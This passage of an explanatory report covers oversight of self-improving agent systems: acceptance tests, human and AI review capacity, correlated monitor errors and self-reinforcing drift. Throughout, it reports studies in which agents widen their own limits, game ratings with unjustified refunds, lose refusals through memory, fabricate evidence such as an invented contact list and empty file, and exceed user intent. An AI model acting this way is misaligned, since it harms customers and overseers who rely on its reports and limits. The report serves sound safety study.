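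The cause of the errors affects how a company should use the test. A company could plan for errors that were spread evenly across conditions. If the test fails repeatedly in only a few conditions, the company needs to know which ones, and one false acceptance is a good reason to re-examine other recent changes to the same agents.

The example company makes far more than 22 decisions. If it tested 120 changes a week at the same error rate, it would expect about four false acceptances a week and more than 200 a year. Most would be harmless individually, but the service agents' prompts would slowly fill with instructions that don't help, and successive changes can influence one another.

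One remedy is to divide the error target, δ, among all planned decisions. Dividing δ by 22 raises the penalty in the worked example from 0.0189 to 0.0235, and the candidate still passes with a score of 0.0215. Dividing δ by a year's 6,240 decisions raises the penalty to 0.0300, and the same candidate fails. Alzahrani describes this kind of control but did not use it in his main runs.

*SGM* (2025) describes a system that uses such a budget to limit the chance that an agent accepts even one non-improving change in an entire run. Gao, Qi and Cui tested two versions of it in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), on agents that were trying to improve their own harnesses for answering questions and writing programs. Each version judged proposed changes in 30 runs of 30 rounds. One accepted none and the other accepted three, so a rule this strict protects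 the current configuration mainly by rejecting nearly every change.

Gao and colleagues instead limit the share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm. If *R* is the number of accepted changes and *F* the number of those that lower performance by at least a set tolerance, they keep the expected value of *F*/*R* below a budget *q* (counting it as zero when the agent has accepted nothing). They set *q* to 0.30. Spread evenly over 30 rounds, this gives 0.01 per round, and the permitted error level in a round is

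α = 0.01 × (changes accepted so far + 1).

The first acceptance requires evidence of 1/α, which is 100 here, measured in much the same way as *E* above. After three acceptances the requirement falls to 25, because one error would then be a smaller share of all acceptances. A language model can shift some of the budget towards promising proposals, and the limit holds even if it chooses badly.

On average, 45.59% of the changes accepted under the simple rule brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% under the new method. The final scores differed much less, with average gains of 23.6 and 24.8 percentage points. The new method's clearer benefit was stability, as the largest drop during a run averaged 5.0 points under the simple rule and 0.05 under the new method. However, the new method accepted only 11 to 21% of the proposals that would have helped. Its formal guarantee is far weaker than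 these results, since it allows an average of up to 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by ten points or more.

The company can easily undo prompt edits, so limiting the share of bad ones seems more useful than a rule that blocks nearly every edit. A higher refund ceiling should get a stricter test, since rolling it back doesn't recover money already refunded.

Both kinds of limit assume that past data remain a fair test. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) treats as an open question whether control over a whole run still holds when an accepted edit changes the conditions of the next test. For instance, once customers learn that agent 17 pays claims of up to $80 without asking, next month's claims may differ considerably from last month's.

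### What a replay leaves out

Alzahrani's simulator can work out what would have happened under any configuration, but a company has only a record of what did happen. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) warns that recorded responses become invalid as soon as the new configuration takes a path that isn't in the record. For example, if agent 17's new prompt instructs it to ask for a photograph of the broken lamp, the old conversation contains no reply to that request.

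Even a harmless difference in behavior can invalidate a replay. If the test software plays back tool responses in a fixed sequence, and the new configuration checks the refund policy before the customer's order instead of after it, the agent receives the wrong document. The software should match each recorded response to the content of the request. When the agent does something the recording doesn't cover, the company could have a language model play the customer. But *Agentic Behavior Engineering* points out that simulators and graders can miss the same problems, so a change that improves results in simulation still needs a limited trial with real work.

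*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes replay in a system that ran live and produced 619 recorded runs. The software feeds the same recorded inputs to an agent with its old and new prompts, then lists the differences, such as which shares the agent would have added, dropped or held in different amounts. An experiment costs tens of dollars. The list shows how a change affected the decisions, but not whether the new decisions are better. A similar list would still help the refunds supervisor, who could review just the claims that agent 17's two configurations settled differently.

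The trial stage is supposed to catch problems the replay misses, but it can react only after something has gone wrong. In stream 42 of Alzahrani's simulation, the procedure added a specialist in extreme losses just before the market suddenly became calm. The rollback worked, but only after a loss of 1.2%.

He also ran 576 episodes with deliberate faults, such as a worker with corrupted instructions or out-of-date information. The teams recovered within three updates in 78% of these episodes. Rollback had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.80, so about one rollback in seven was unnecessary and one necessary rollback in five did not happen. The example company's trial on one in ten conversations would limit the harm from a late or missing rollback, but it would take longer to reveal a rare problem.

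### When the objective or the overseer fails

An acceptance test can work as designed and still approve harmful changes if it measures the wrong thing. Alzahrani tested this by replacing his usual objective, which penalizes risk and cost, with investment return alone. Over successive updates, a gap grew between utility in the trial stage and utility once the configuration was fully in use. The usual objective produced no such gap. He tried only one faulty objective, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

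If the example company's test scored changes by the share of conversations settled without staff, the prompt line that makes it tiresome to ask for a person would raise the score in nearly every block of the replay. The line would have a large mean improvement and a small uncertainty penalty, so it would pass more easily than most real improvements. Better statistics can't correct this, so the company needs a second measure that doesn't affect the meta-agent's score, such as the number of customers who write again about the same parcel.

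A wrong objective is one of four ways oversight itself can fail, according to Alzahrani. Reviewers may also trust a passing score and a plausible explanation and approve a change without reading it. Sign-off can become a formality, especially when most proposals pass, and even more so when reviewers have too many to read. Finally, the fixed limits may contain a mistake. If an engineer typed $1,000 instead of $100 as the maximum refund, the validity check would enforce the wrong number.

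He recommends that whoever sets the objective, the margin and the rollback thresholds should not also build the model that proposes changes, and that an independent reviewer should have the power to approve and halt those changes. This applies separation of duties to the test itself. The advice is sensible, but he did not evaluate human sign-off.

His other evidence is also limited because he designed the simulator himself, including how competent each worker is in each kind of market. He also wrote his own versions of the competing methods, and nothing ran live. A secondary check on historical market data had only 18 test periods, too few to tell the adaptive methods apart. A company should therefore not expect a 3.4% error rate from its own test. The benefit of comparing configurations on identical inputs and the arithmetic of repeated decisions carry over more easily, because neither depends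 on the details of a simulated market.

### Auditing safety tools that agents write

Alzahrani's closed list excludes free-form program code, but *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, EVOLVE, that allows it. In EVOLVE, language models write the tools that check whether another agent's actions are safe. Each tool is a short program that takes a user's request and the agent's planned action and reports whether it finds a risk. Under Hossain and Mahmud's rule, an agent could not change these tools at all, because they are enforcement settings.

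When EVOLVE encounters a new kind of risk, one model call writes a tool for it. A second call looks for a similar tool in the library and merges the two. After a test run in a sandbox, another language model audits the code for ten known types of weakness, such as letting an attacker inject commands or storing private data unencrypted. If the auditor finds one, it repairs the tool and checks it again, for up to three rounds. EVOLVE discards tools that still fail.

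The audit was necessary because, with two of the models tested, an average of more than a fifth of new tools contained at least one of the ten weaknesses, even though the prompts warned against them. One tool for checking emails about medical matters could expose sensitive information in a log. After the audit, the share of risky tools fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tasks with GPT-4o.

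Those figures come from the auditor judging its own repairs, so Yang and colleagues also asked four security researchers to inspect samples of tools without seeing the auditor's verdicts. On three benchmarks, the researchers found 32, 29 and 25 vulnerable tools per 120 before the audit, and 10, 9 and 7 afterwards. Overall, the share fell from 24% to 7%, which is good evidence that the audit removes real flaws.

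Yang and colleagues report no test of EVOLVE without its auditor, so it is unknown how much the audit helps the system recognise dangerous actions. They did test it without its risk analysis, which lowered the F1 score from 0.91 to 0.64, and without merging, which lowered it to 0.89. The auditor is also less independent than its name suggests, because it is the same underlying model with a different prompt. The researchers still found 26 tools vulnerable after repair, six of which the auditor had judged safe.

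The audit is also narrower than an acceptance test. It checks whether a tool's code is sound, but it doesn't compare the merged tool's results on earlier cases with those of the version it replaces. A merged tool could therefore pass the audit and miss a danger that the old version caught.

Suppose the company let its meta-agent improve a tool that detects fraudulent refund claims. The company would need the code audit, and it should also run the old and new versions of the tool on last year's confirmed frauds and a sample of honest claims. The security lead could then read the claims that the two versions classify differently before deciding whether to approve the new one.

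## Reviewing more changes than people can read

The security lead can spend an afternoon comparing two versions of a fraud detector, but the company's meta-agent proposes 120 changes a week. If all 120 pass the automatic tests and a proper review takes 25 minutes per change, the supervisors need 50 hours a week. If they have 20 hours between them, they can review 48 proposals, leaving 72 unreviewed.

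### What happens to the other 72

Unread proposals can wait in a queue, but the queue then grows by 72 a week. After ten weeks it holds 720 proposals, and a new one waits 15 weeks for review. By then its evidence is out of date. A proposal to raise a ceiling because many parcels broke in December would come up for review in the spring, and the meta-agent might have drafted it for a version of the agent that no longer exists.

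The supervisors could instead shorten each review to ten minutes and get through all 120. Ten minutes is enough to read the change and the stated reason, but probably not to recount the claims or open any of the conversations, which are the checks most likely to expose a bad proposal.

The company could instead automatically approve any proposal that nobody has read by Friday, which would be 3,744 changes a year. If 2% of all proposals are harmful and the unread ones are a random selection, about 75 of the roughly 125 harmful proposals the meta-agent submits each year would take effect unread.

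In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that any oversight that relies on people to handle escalated decisions at human speed will become saturated. They add that this can happen unnoticed long before a specific failure gets through. Their report is an analytical framework with no measurements of its own, but some measurements are now available from software development.

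### One company's code reviews

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company where all three things happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

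The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level because more people were also writing code, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
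| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. A queue also formed. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times fell in 2026, but He and colleagues attribute this to work that bypassed human review, since late in the period the company began automatically approving some pull requests after an AI had reviewed them.

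### What flat rates can show

None of this caused a visible drop in quality. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have had to undo much more of the unread code if it had often broken the product.

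The same figures are weak evidence of how well people reviewed. A merge rate is the share of proposals that are approved and merged, so a company that approved everything unread would have a merge rate of 100%. The review process at this company had also changed.

The revert rate has a different weakness. If engineers undo every harmful change they notice and no others, then

P(reverted) = P(harmful) × P(noticed | harmful).

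If 4% of changes are harmful and engineers notice and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. The rate is also 2% if 8% are harmful and engineers catch only a quarter. Less reading could plausibly both increase the share of changes that are harmful and reduce the share of those that engineers notice. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Even if the rate of harmful changes stayed constant, the higher volume would mean 3.1 times as many of them.

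The study covers people at one company who wrote code with AI tools, and no meta-agent was involved. Reverts would probably be an even weaker signal in the customer-service example, because bad code often fails a test or stops a program, while a prompt line that makes it tedious for customers to ask for a person produces no error message.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with one. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat it. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The 50% rate dates from before the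 study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so the fleets can account for only part of this group's low review rate.

Review doesn't necessarily focus on the contributors who need it most, either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, among open-source changes made by people with AI, those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster than those from core members. The company also can't count on AI-written changes being quicker to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. Research by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

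### Inattention or good proposals

Whether ten-minute reviews would be good enough depends on how carefully people read when requests keep coming. Some of the best data concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user's permission before it runs commands or modifies files. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

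Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, but an approval rate alone can't show this. If 2% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. A reviewer who stops one in seven dangerous requests and no safe ones approves 99.7%. Ordinary variation in the requests could easily hide this difference of less than two percentage points.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they will disagree when a question seems worth their time. However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

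A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

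Every planted command was dangerous, so good proposals can't explain why testers approved them. The testers were inattentive, and more so as the session went on. Most of the 97% need not be mistakes, since most ordinary requests are probably safe, as Anthropic says. Inattention and good proposals both contribute to the high approval rate, so only the planted commands show how much protection the approvals provide.

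Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to support an automatic reviewer in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. A supervisor who has 25 minutes for each proposal and answers for the refunds team's losses should do considerably better. If the supervisor has 120 proposals a week and ten minutes for each, their situation is more like the testers'.

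The company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among real proposals, as Reid and colleagues recommend. For example, a planted proposal might cite 31 claims when the database holds 13. The software must ensure that approving a planted proposal has no effect. With one planted each week, the company would have 52 results after a year, enough to tell reviewers who catch 80% of the errors from reviewers who catch half.

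### Slowing down, grouping and sorting

The most direct remedy is to find another 30 hours of supervisors' time. This works as long as the number of proposals stays at 120, but a meta-agent can double its output overnight, faster than the company can double its staff.

The company can also limit the meta-agent to the 48 proposals a week that people can read. Some useful changes would then have to wait, but the loss may be smaller than it looks, because most of the edits that passed a simple test in ZayxShawn's experiments brought no improvement. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. Measures that can warn of overload include the age of the queue, the time spent on each approval and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Any limit should count individual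 edits, because the meta-agent could get around a limit on proposals by putting more edits in each one.

Batching saves time when many proposals are nearly identical. If the meta-agent wants to add one sentence to all 40 prompts, 40 separate reviews take almost 17 hours. One full review of the sentence, plus two minutes on each agent, takes an hour and 45 minutes. But a single mistake can reach all 40 agents. The sentence "Handle requests without unnecessary questions" may be harmless for 39 agents but dangerous for agent A, which approves access to company records. Reviewers use the two minutes per agent to look for such exceptions.

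Sorting by risk reserves people's attention for the changes that could do the most damage. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that checks should come before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. In the example, fixed code could send 48 proposals a week to the supervisors and approve the other 72 automatically. Suppose it wrongly sends a fifth of the harmful proposals to automatic approval:

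120 × 52 × 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 25 a year.

The 25 harmful changes that pass unread are a third of the 75 that would pass if the company chose which proposals to review at random. Review also becomes more worthwhile, since about 4% of the proposals people read are harmful, compared with 0.7% of those approved automatically. But more than 25 harmful changes take effect in total, because supervisors make mistakes too. If they catch 80% of the 100 harmful proposals they read, another 20 get through.

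Prompt edits are the hardest changes to sort by risk because code can't predict their effects. Small increases in a refund ceiling could also add up without anyone reading them, so the code should compare each proposed configuration with the last one a person approved. The meta-agent should not influence how its own proposals are categorized by risk.

Supervisors can check the sorting for bad failures by reading a random sample of the automatically approved changes, but a small sample can't confirm that the sorting works well. Reading four a week takes an hour and 40 minutes and covers 208 a year. The supervisors would expect to find only one or two of the 25 harmful changes, and those would already be in effect. Even if they found none all year, they couldn't rule out a true number above 50 at the usual 95% confidence level.

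A limit on proposals is the best starting point for the example company because it is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require predicting which changes are dangerous. Batching can also help reviewers cover more changes in the same number of hours. Automatic approval is easiest to justify for changes that narrow an agent's authority or that the company can undo without loss.

### Agents that review other agents

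A company that wants all 120 changes may prefer to have other agents read them. Joshi, Shukla and colleagues argue for this in *Meta-Governance Architectures for Multi-Agent System Safety, Alignment, Governance, and Security*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They say specialised governance agents should monitor and control the working ones because attacks can spread between agents faster than people can respond. They claim that such agents handled over 90% of decisions automatically, intervened in less than a second and achieved 100% compliance with safety-critical policies. In the example, 90% automation would leave people with 12 proposals a week, which would take five hours to read.

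Joshi and colleagues say they validated their principles through "deployment scenarios" with more than 100 agents in finance, healthcare and pharmaceuticals. Their abstract doesn't specify whether these were live systems or exercises, and it gives no error rate for the automated decisions. The 90% is the share of decisions that agents handled, correctly or not, so a program that approved everything would score 100%.

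In another paper that describes their tests more fully, Joshi, Shukla and colleagues report that their system detected over 97% of attacks of five kinds and kept compliance above 99% with up to 1,000 agents. The tests used controlled simulations and invented situations from particular sectors. The results suggest that the design can cope with large numbers of agents under conditions its designers chose. But a prompt edit that discourages customers from asking to speak to a person isn't an attack and may break no written policy, so the company can't tell from these rates how often a governance agent would approve such an edit.

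Anthropic has tested an automatic reviewer, a language model that examines each risky action before Claude Code carries it out. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. It also blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and would have allowed only six that they stopped.

The reviewer did less well on subtler cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

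The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer was less accurate when it also saw the explanations and the results of tool calls. A governance agent could likewise judge an edit from the old and new configurations and the claims database, without seeing the meta-agent's stated reason.

The other feature is that Anthropic's reviewer examines an instruction when one agent hands it to another. It checks at that point because the second agent receives the instruction as though a user had written it, so the task looks authorised. A governance agent should likewise examine a prompt edit before it takes effect, because once the edit is in agent 17's prompt, it looks like company policy.

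The error rates may not apply to prompt edits, because the harm from a prompt edit depends on hundreds of later conversations, while a command to delete a database is visibly dangerous.

### Errors that proposer and reviewer share

A harmful proposal usually reaches the reviewer because the meta-agent thought it was a good one. If the same model reviews it, it may well think so too. Suppose the meta-agent and the governance agent would each, on average, fail to recognise a share *m* of harmful drafts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Among the harmful drafts that the meta-agent failed to recognise and so proposed, the governance agent misses a share

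P(reviewer misses | proposer missed) = *m* + ρ(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 20% and 125 harmful proposals a year, this gives:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Harmful proposals the reviewer misses | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20% | 25 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 75 |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 125 |

A governance agent that catches 80% of harmful drafts in a general test could therefore catch only 40% of those the meta-agent submits. The correlation between the two agents' errors is unknown, and the company can't measure it with planted errors that people wrote. It would have to test the governance agent on the meta-agent's own past mistakes.

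Reid and colleagues warn that language models that evaluate other systems can have this problem, and may also agree too readily with those systems. EVOLVE's auditor ran on the same model that wrote the safety tools, which may be why it approved a few faulty ones.

Using a different company's model as the reviewer should reduce the correlation, but it is no guarantee. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents built on models from several companies worked together to organise an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

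A reviewer's sources therefore matter as much as its model. The governance agent should count agent 17's 31 claims directly in the claims database, because a file attached by the meta-agent could repeat the meta-agent's mistake. The meta-agent also must not be allowed to edit the governance agent. A company that buys such a system should ask about both points. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents on agents, and only four clearly showed that an agent's work was checked by something independent of that agent. Some of the other systems may have had independent checks that the documents didn't describe.

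### How much to tell a governance agent

Longer instructions for a governance agent aren't always better. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, added a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters to the prompts of agents working on simulated healthcare administration. The benchmark has 75 tasks in three areas, and the score measures how well the agents did their own tasks. Despite its title, the study has no agents that review other agents' changes.

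On weaker models, the full procedure did not reliably help. A single sentence telling the agent to reread everything it had saved raised the number of completed tasks from two to four out of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 4.8, the full procedure raised success at asking insurers to approve treatment from 24% to 40%, but it made no net difference on another leading model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it improved performance on these requests but worsened it on the insurers' own reviews of treatment.

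Opus 4.8 did better still when the procedure came with a description of what a finished case should contain, drawn from that case's own policy and published standards. It succeeded on 17 of 25 approval requests at the first attempt, compared with 10 under the general procedure alone, though these are single trials on small samples. A governance agent could similarly use a short list of conditions for each type of change, such as what a proposal to raise a refund ceiling must show before it passes. The company could compare that list with a general procedure on old proposals whose results it already knows.

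## How configuration changes reinforce themselves

Human reviewers and governance agents usually judge one proposal at a time, but accepting a proposal can affect which ones come next. Suppose agent 17's $80 refund ceiling lets it settle more claims on the spot, and its customers rate it more highly. The meta-agent reads the ratings and proposes higher ceilings for ten other agents. Their ratings rise too, so the evidence for generous refunds looks stronger the next month, although nobody has checked whether the refunds were justified.

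The $80 ceiling would then be a self-reinforcing change, meaning a configuration change that makes the meta-agent more likely to propose, or the company more likely to accept, further changes in the same direction. Such a change can be useful. For example, a tool that finds a customer's past orders may produce clearer logs, which help the meta-agent choose better tools. A series of similar changes isn't necessarily self-reinforcing. Ceilings may keep rising only because a new courier breaks more parcels every month.

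### Four routes from one change to the next

The ceilings in this example rise because earlier changes alter the evidence the meta-agent learns from, which includes handovers to staff as well as ratings. Customers who learn of agent 17's ceiling may start claiming $85. The agent passes those claims to staff, and the meta-agent treats the handovers as a reason to raise the ceiling again. The $100 limit eventually stops the increases, but there is no similar limit on changes to prompts.

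A change can also alter the test used to judge later changes. Suppose the company refreshes its test set every month with recent conversations. The meta-agent adds a line to the prompts that makes it tedious to ask for a person, so fewer customers ask. The next test set then contains fewer such requests, so it shows less of the damage from a second line of the same kind, even though the meta-agent never edited the test. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more direct loop in agents that grade their own work and train on the results. If an attacker biases the grades, the agent learns to produce the answers the attacker prefers, which shifts the grades further.

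A meta-agent's changes can also help it gain authority to make larger ones. Suppose the company lets the meta-agent raise ceilings by $5 without approval once 50 of its proposals have passed without a complaint. Small increases rarely cause complaints, so the meta-agent soon qualifies for $10 increases, and its unreviewed changes count towards the next extension. An agent that can edit its own permissions can extend its authority without building such a record. In Hossain and Mahmud's study, the unprotected model widened its own limits in 35% of cases.

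Finally, a change can alter the text the meta-agent uses to write later versions. The company's meta-agent is not allowed to edit its own configuration, including its memory, but it drafts new prompts from old ones. If agent 17 has the best ratings, its prompt becomes the template for others. The sentence "Offer a refund before the customer asks" then appears in most of the 40 prompts, and the meta-agent finds it when it next looks for what successful agents have in common. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar process, in which a strategy that breaks the rules but earns high rewards spreads through a group as agents imitate it.

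A change can reinforce itself through several routes at once, so closing one may not be enough. If the company adjusted the ratings to account for refund size, the prompts would still contain the sentence about offering refunds.

### A model of drift

The simplest model treats drift as a single number, *d*. Drift is the accumulated difference in behaviour from a reference configuration, which is a frozen version that people have approved. In each round,

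*d*ₜ₊₁ = *g* × *d*ₜ + *u*.

Here *u* is the drift added in each round regardless of earlier changes, such as drift caused by a steady supply of broken parcels. The gain, *g*, is the amount of drift that each existing unit of drift leaves in the next round. It includes both the changes that drift encourages and the corrections that tests, reviewers and rollbacks make. If each unit of drift leads to another 0.2 units and reviewers then remove 15% of the total, *g* is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. If they remove 20%, *g* is 0.96.

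The table shows the drift when *u* is 1 and the agents start at the reference configuration. In the last column, the push stops after round 20 and the model runs for another ten rounds with *u* = 0.

| Gain (*g*) | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30, without the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 148.6 |

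With a gain of 0.8, drift settles at *u*/(1 − *g*) = 5. With a gain of 1.1, it reaches about 57 after 20 rounds and would keep growing even if the push stopped. A gain just below 1 can still be a problem, since at 0.96 drift settles at 25, five times as high as at 0.8.

Growing drift doesn't prove that the gain is above 1. With a gain of exactly 1, a constant push adds one unit per round. Random pushes also move a configuration away from its starting point. If each push is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the typical distance after 20 rounds is √20, or about 4.5. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations that model drift this way, in which behaviour changed significantly after roughly 1,000 interactions, though the survey treats that figure only as an order of magnitude. *Agent Drift* (2026) makes the stronger claim that drift accelerates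 itself through agents' shared memory, without any retraining. In the model above, that requires a gain greater than 1.

The gain is hard to measure because the company sees only the total drift. Suppose the average ceiling rises by $2.00 one month, $2.20 the next and $2.42 the month after. A gain of 1.1 would produce these increases, but they could also come from a courier breaking 10% more parcels each month. The gain may also change, for instance when reviewers notice the trend and become stricter. Drift in prompts is even harder to measure because it has no obvious unit.

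The company would have to break the loop for some of its agents to separate the two explanations. The meta-agent could base its proposals for 20 agents on their current conversations, and its proposals for the other 20 on conversations with agents that still run the reference configuration. If ceilings rose faster in the first group, the difference would be an estimate of the feedback's effect. The experiment would take months, and agents in the second group might miss useful changes.

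### Agents that learn from their own history

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. In one experiment, which closely resembles the refund example, a simulated service agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds and kept a memory of its actions and their ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

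In this experiment, the agent's own action produced the evidence that changed its later behaviour, which is the first half of a self-reinforcing loop. The logs make this explanation plausible, but each measurement used only ten queries. Rerunning the experiment with that refund removed from the memory would show whether the refund caused the collapse.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each paired a new query with a list of past actions and their ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the kind of action that had earned good ratings instead of the one the user or the business needed. No model did so without the past ratings. Because people wrote these histories, the cases show how strongly misleading evidence affects an agent, but not how often an agent would produce such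 evidence itself.

The largest decline was in a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past work and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues let it build up this memory over three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the memory and fell to 54.4% with it. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memory, it neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

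That is a serious degradation, but it doesn't prove self-reinforcement. The researchers compared the agent before the first round and after the third, so the figures don't show whether one round's memories made the next round's worse. The memory also made the agent's prompt longer, and adding other text might have reduced refusals too.

A short instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, helped somewhat. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the unsafe share of the 40 handwritten cases fell from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither figure returned to the level measured without memory.

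*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the 40 cases with eleven newer models. The two teams share a laboratory and several authors, so the replication isn't independent. In the ten customer service cases, ten models gave no unsafe answers without memory, and the other gave one. With memory, ten models gave unsafe answers in at least nine of the ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none, in customer service or in any other area.

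The sales results are harder to interpret, because every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases even without the memory. The precautionary instruction also worked less well than before. In customer service, the ten affected models still gave unsafe answers in 70% to 100% of cases, and in sales two models did worse with it than without it. Newer models are not generally immune, although one avoided the problem completely. The replication left out the refusal test, so the fall from 99.4% to 54.4% still describes a single model from 2025.

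None of these studies has one agent managing others. In the customer-service example, the meta-agent would learn from 40 agents' ratings instead of its own, so a single lucky refund should matter less. But if customers of all 40 agents give high ratings for unjustified refunds, the extra data would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) surveys 683 papers and is cautious about the cause of such declines. It calls the repeated selection of locally successful changes "a possible mechanism of endogenous drift", meaning drift that arises within the system. It also notes that the test may change along with the agent, in which case a complete record of accepted changes could still miss the drift. Few of the studies it reviews check whether a repaired agent stays repaired once it starts learning again.

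### Tests that favour the wrong changes

AFlow is closer to a meta-agent than an agent with a memory is, because it redesigns the workflow that other model calls follow. Shao and colleagues had it improve a workflow for programming tasks over 20 rounds. The initial workflow wrote an answer in a single step, and the best design made three independent attempts and chose among them. On the requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful results rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

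Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous. The step that selects among the three attempts favors detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of requests, all three would refuse in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases, which is close to the measured 5.6% and supports this explanation. One change that the test rewarded is therefore enough to explain the result, without any feedback between rounds. When the researchers added a safety instruction to the selection step, refusals rose only to 13.1%.

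*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that changes can build on each other, in this case usefully. The system started with a simple coding agent and an archive of its versions. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a version from the archive and gave it the logs of its own test results. That version proposed an improvement and edited its own code. The system then tested the new version on programming tasks and archived it if it could still edit code. The system was more likely to pick versions with high scores and few descendants.

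The share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark. When the researchers ran the same search with the original agent making all the edits, the gains tapered off quickly. Edits that made the agent a better programmer apparently also made it better at editing itself. This comparison breaks the loop, as a measurement of *g* requires, but it measures growth in ability, not in harm. It is also slow, since a single run on SWE-bench Verified takes about two weeks.

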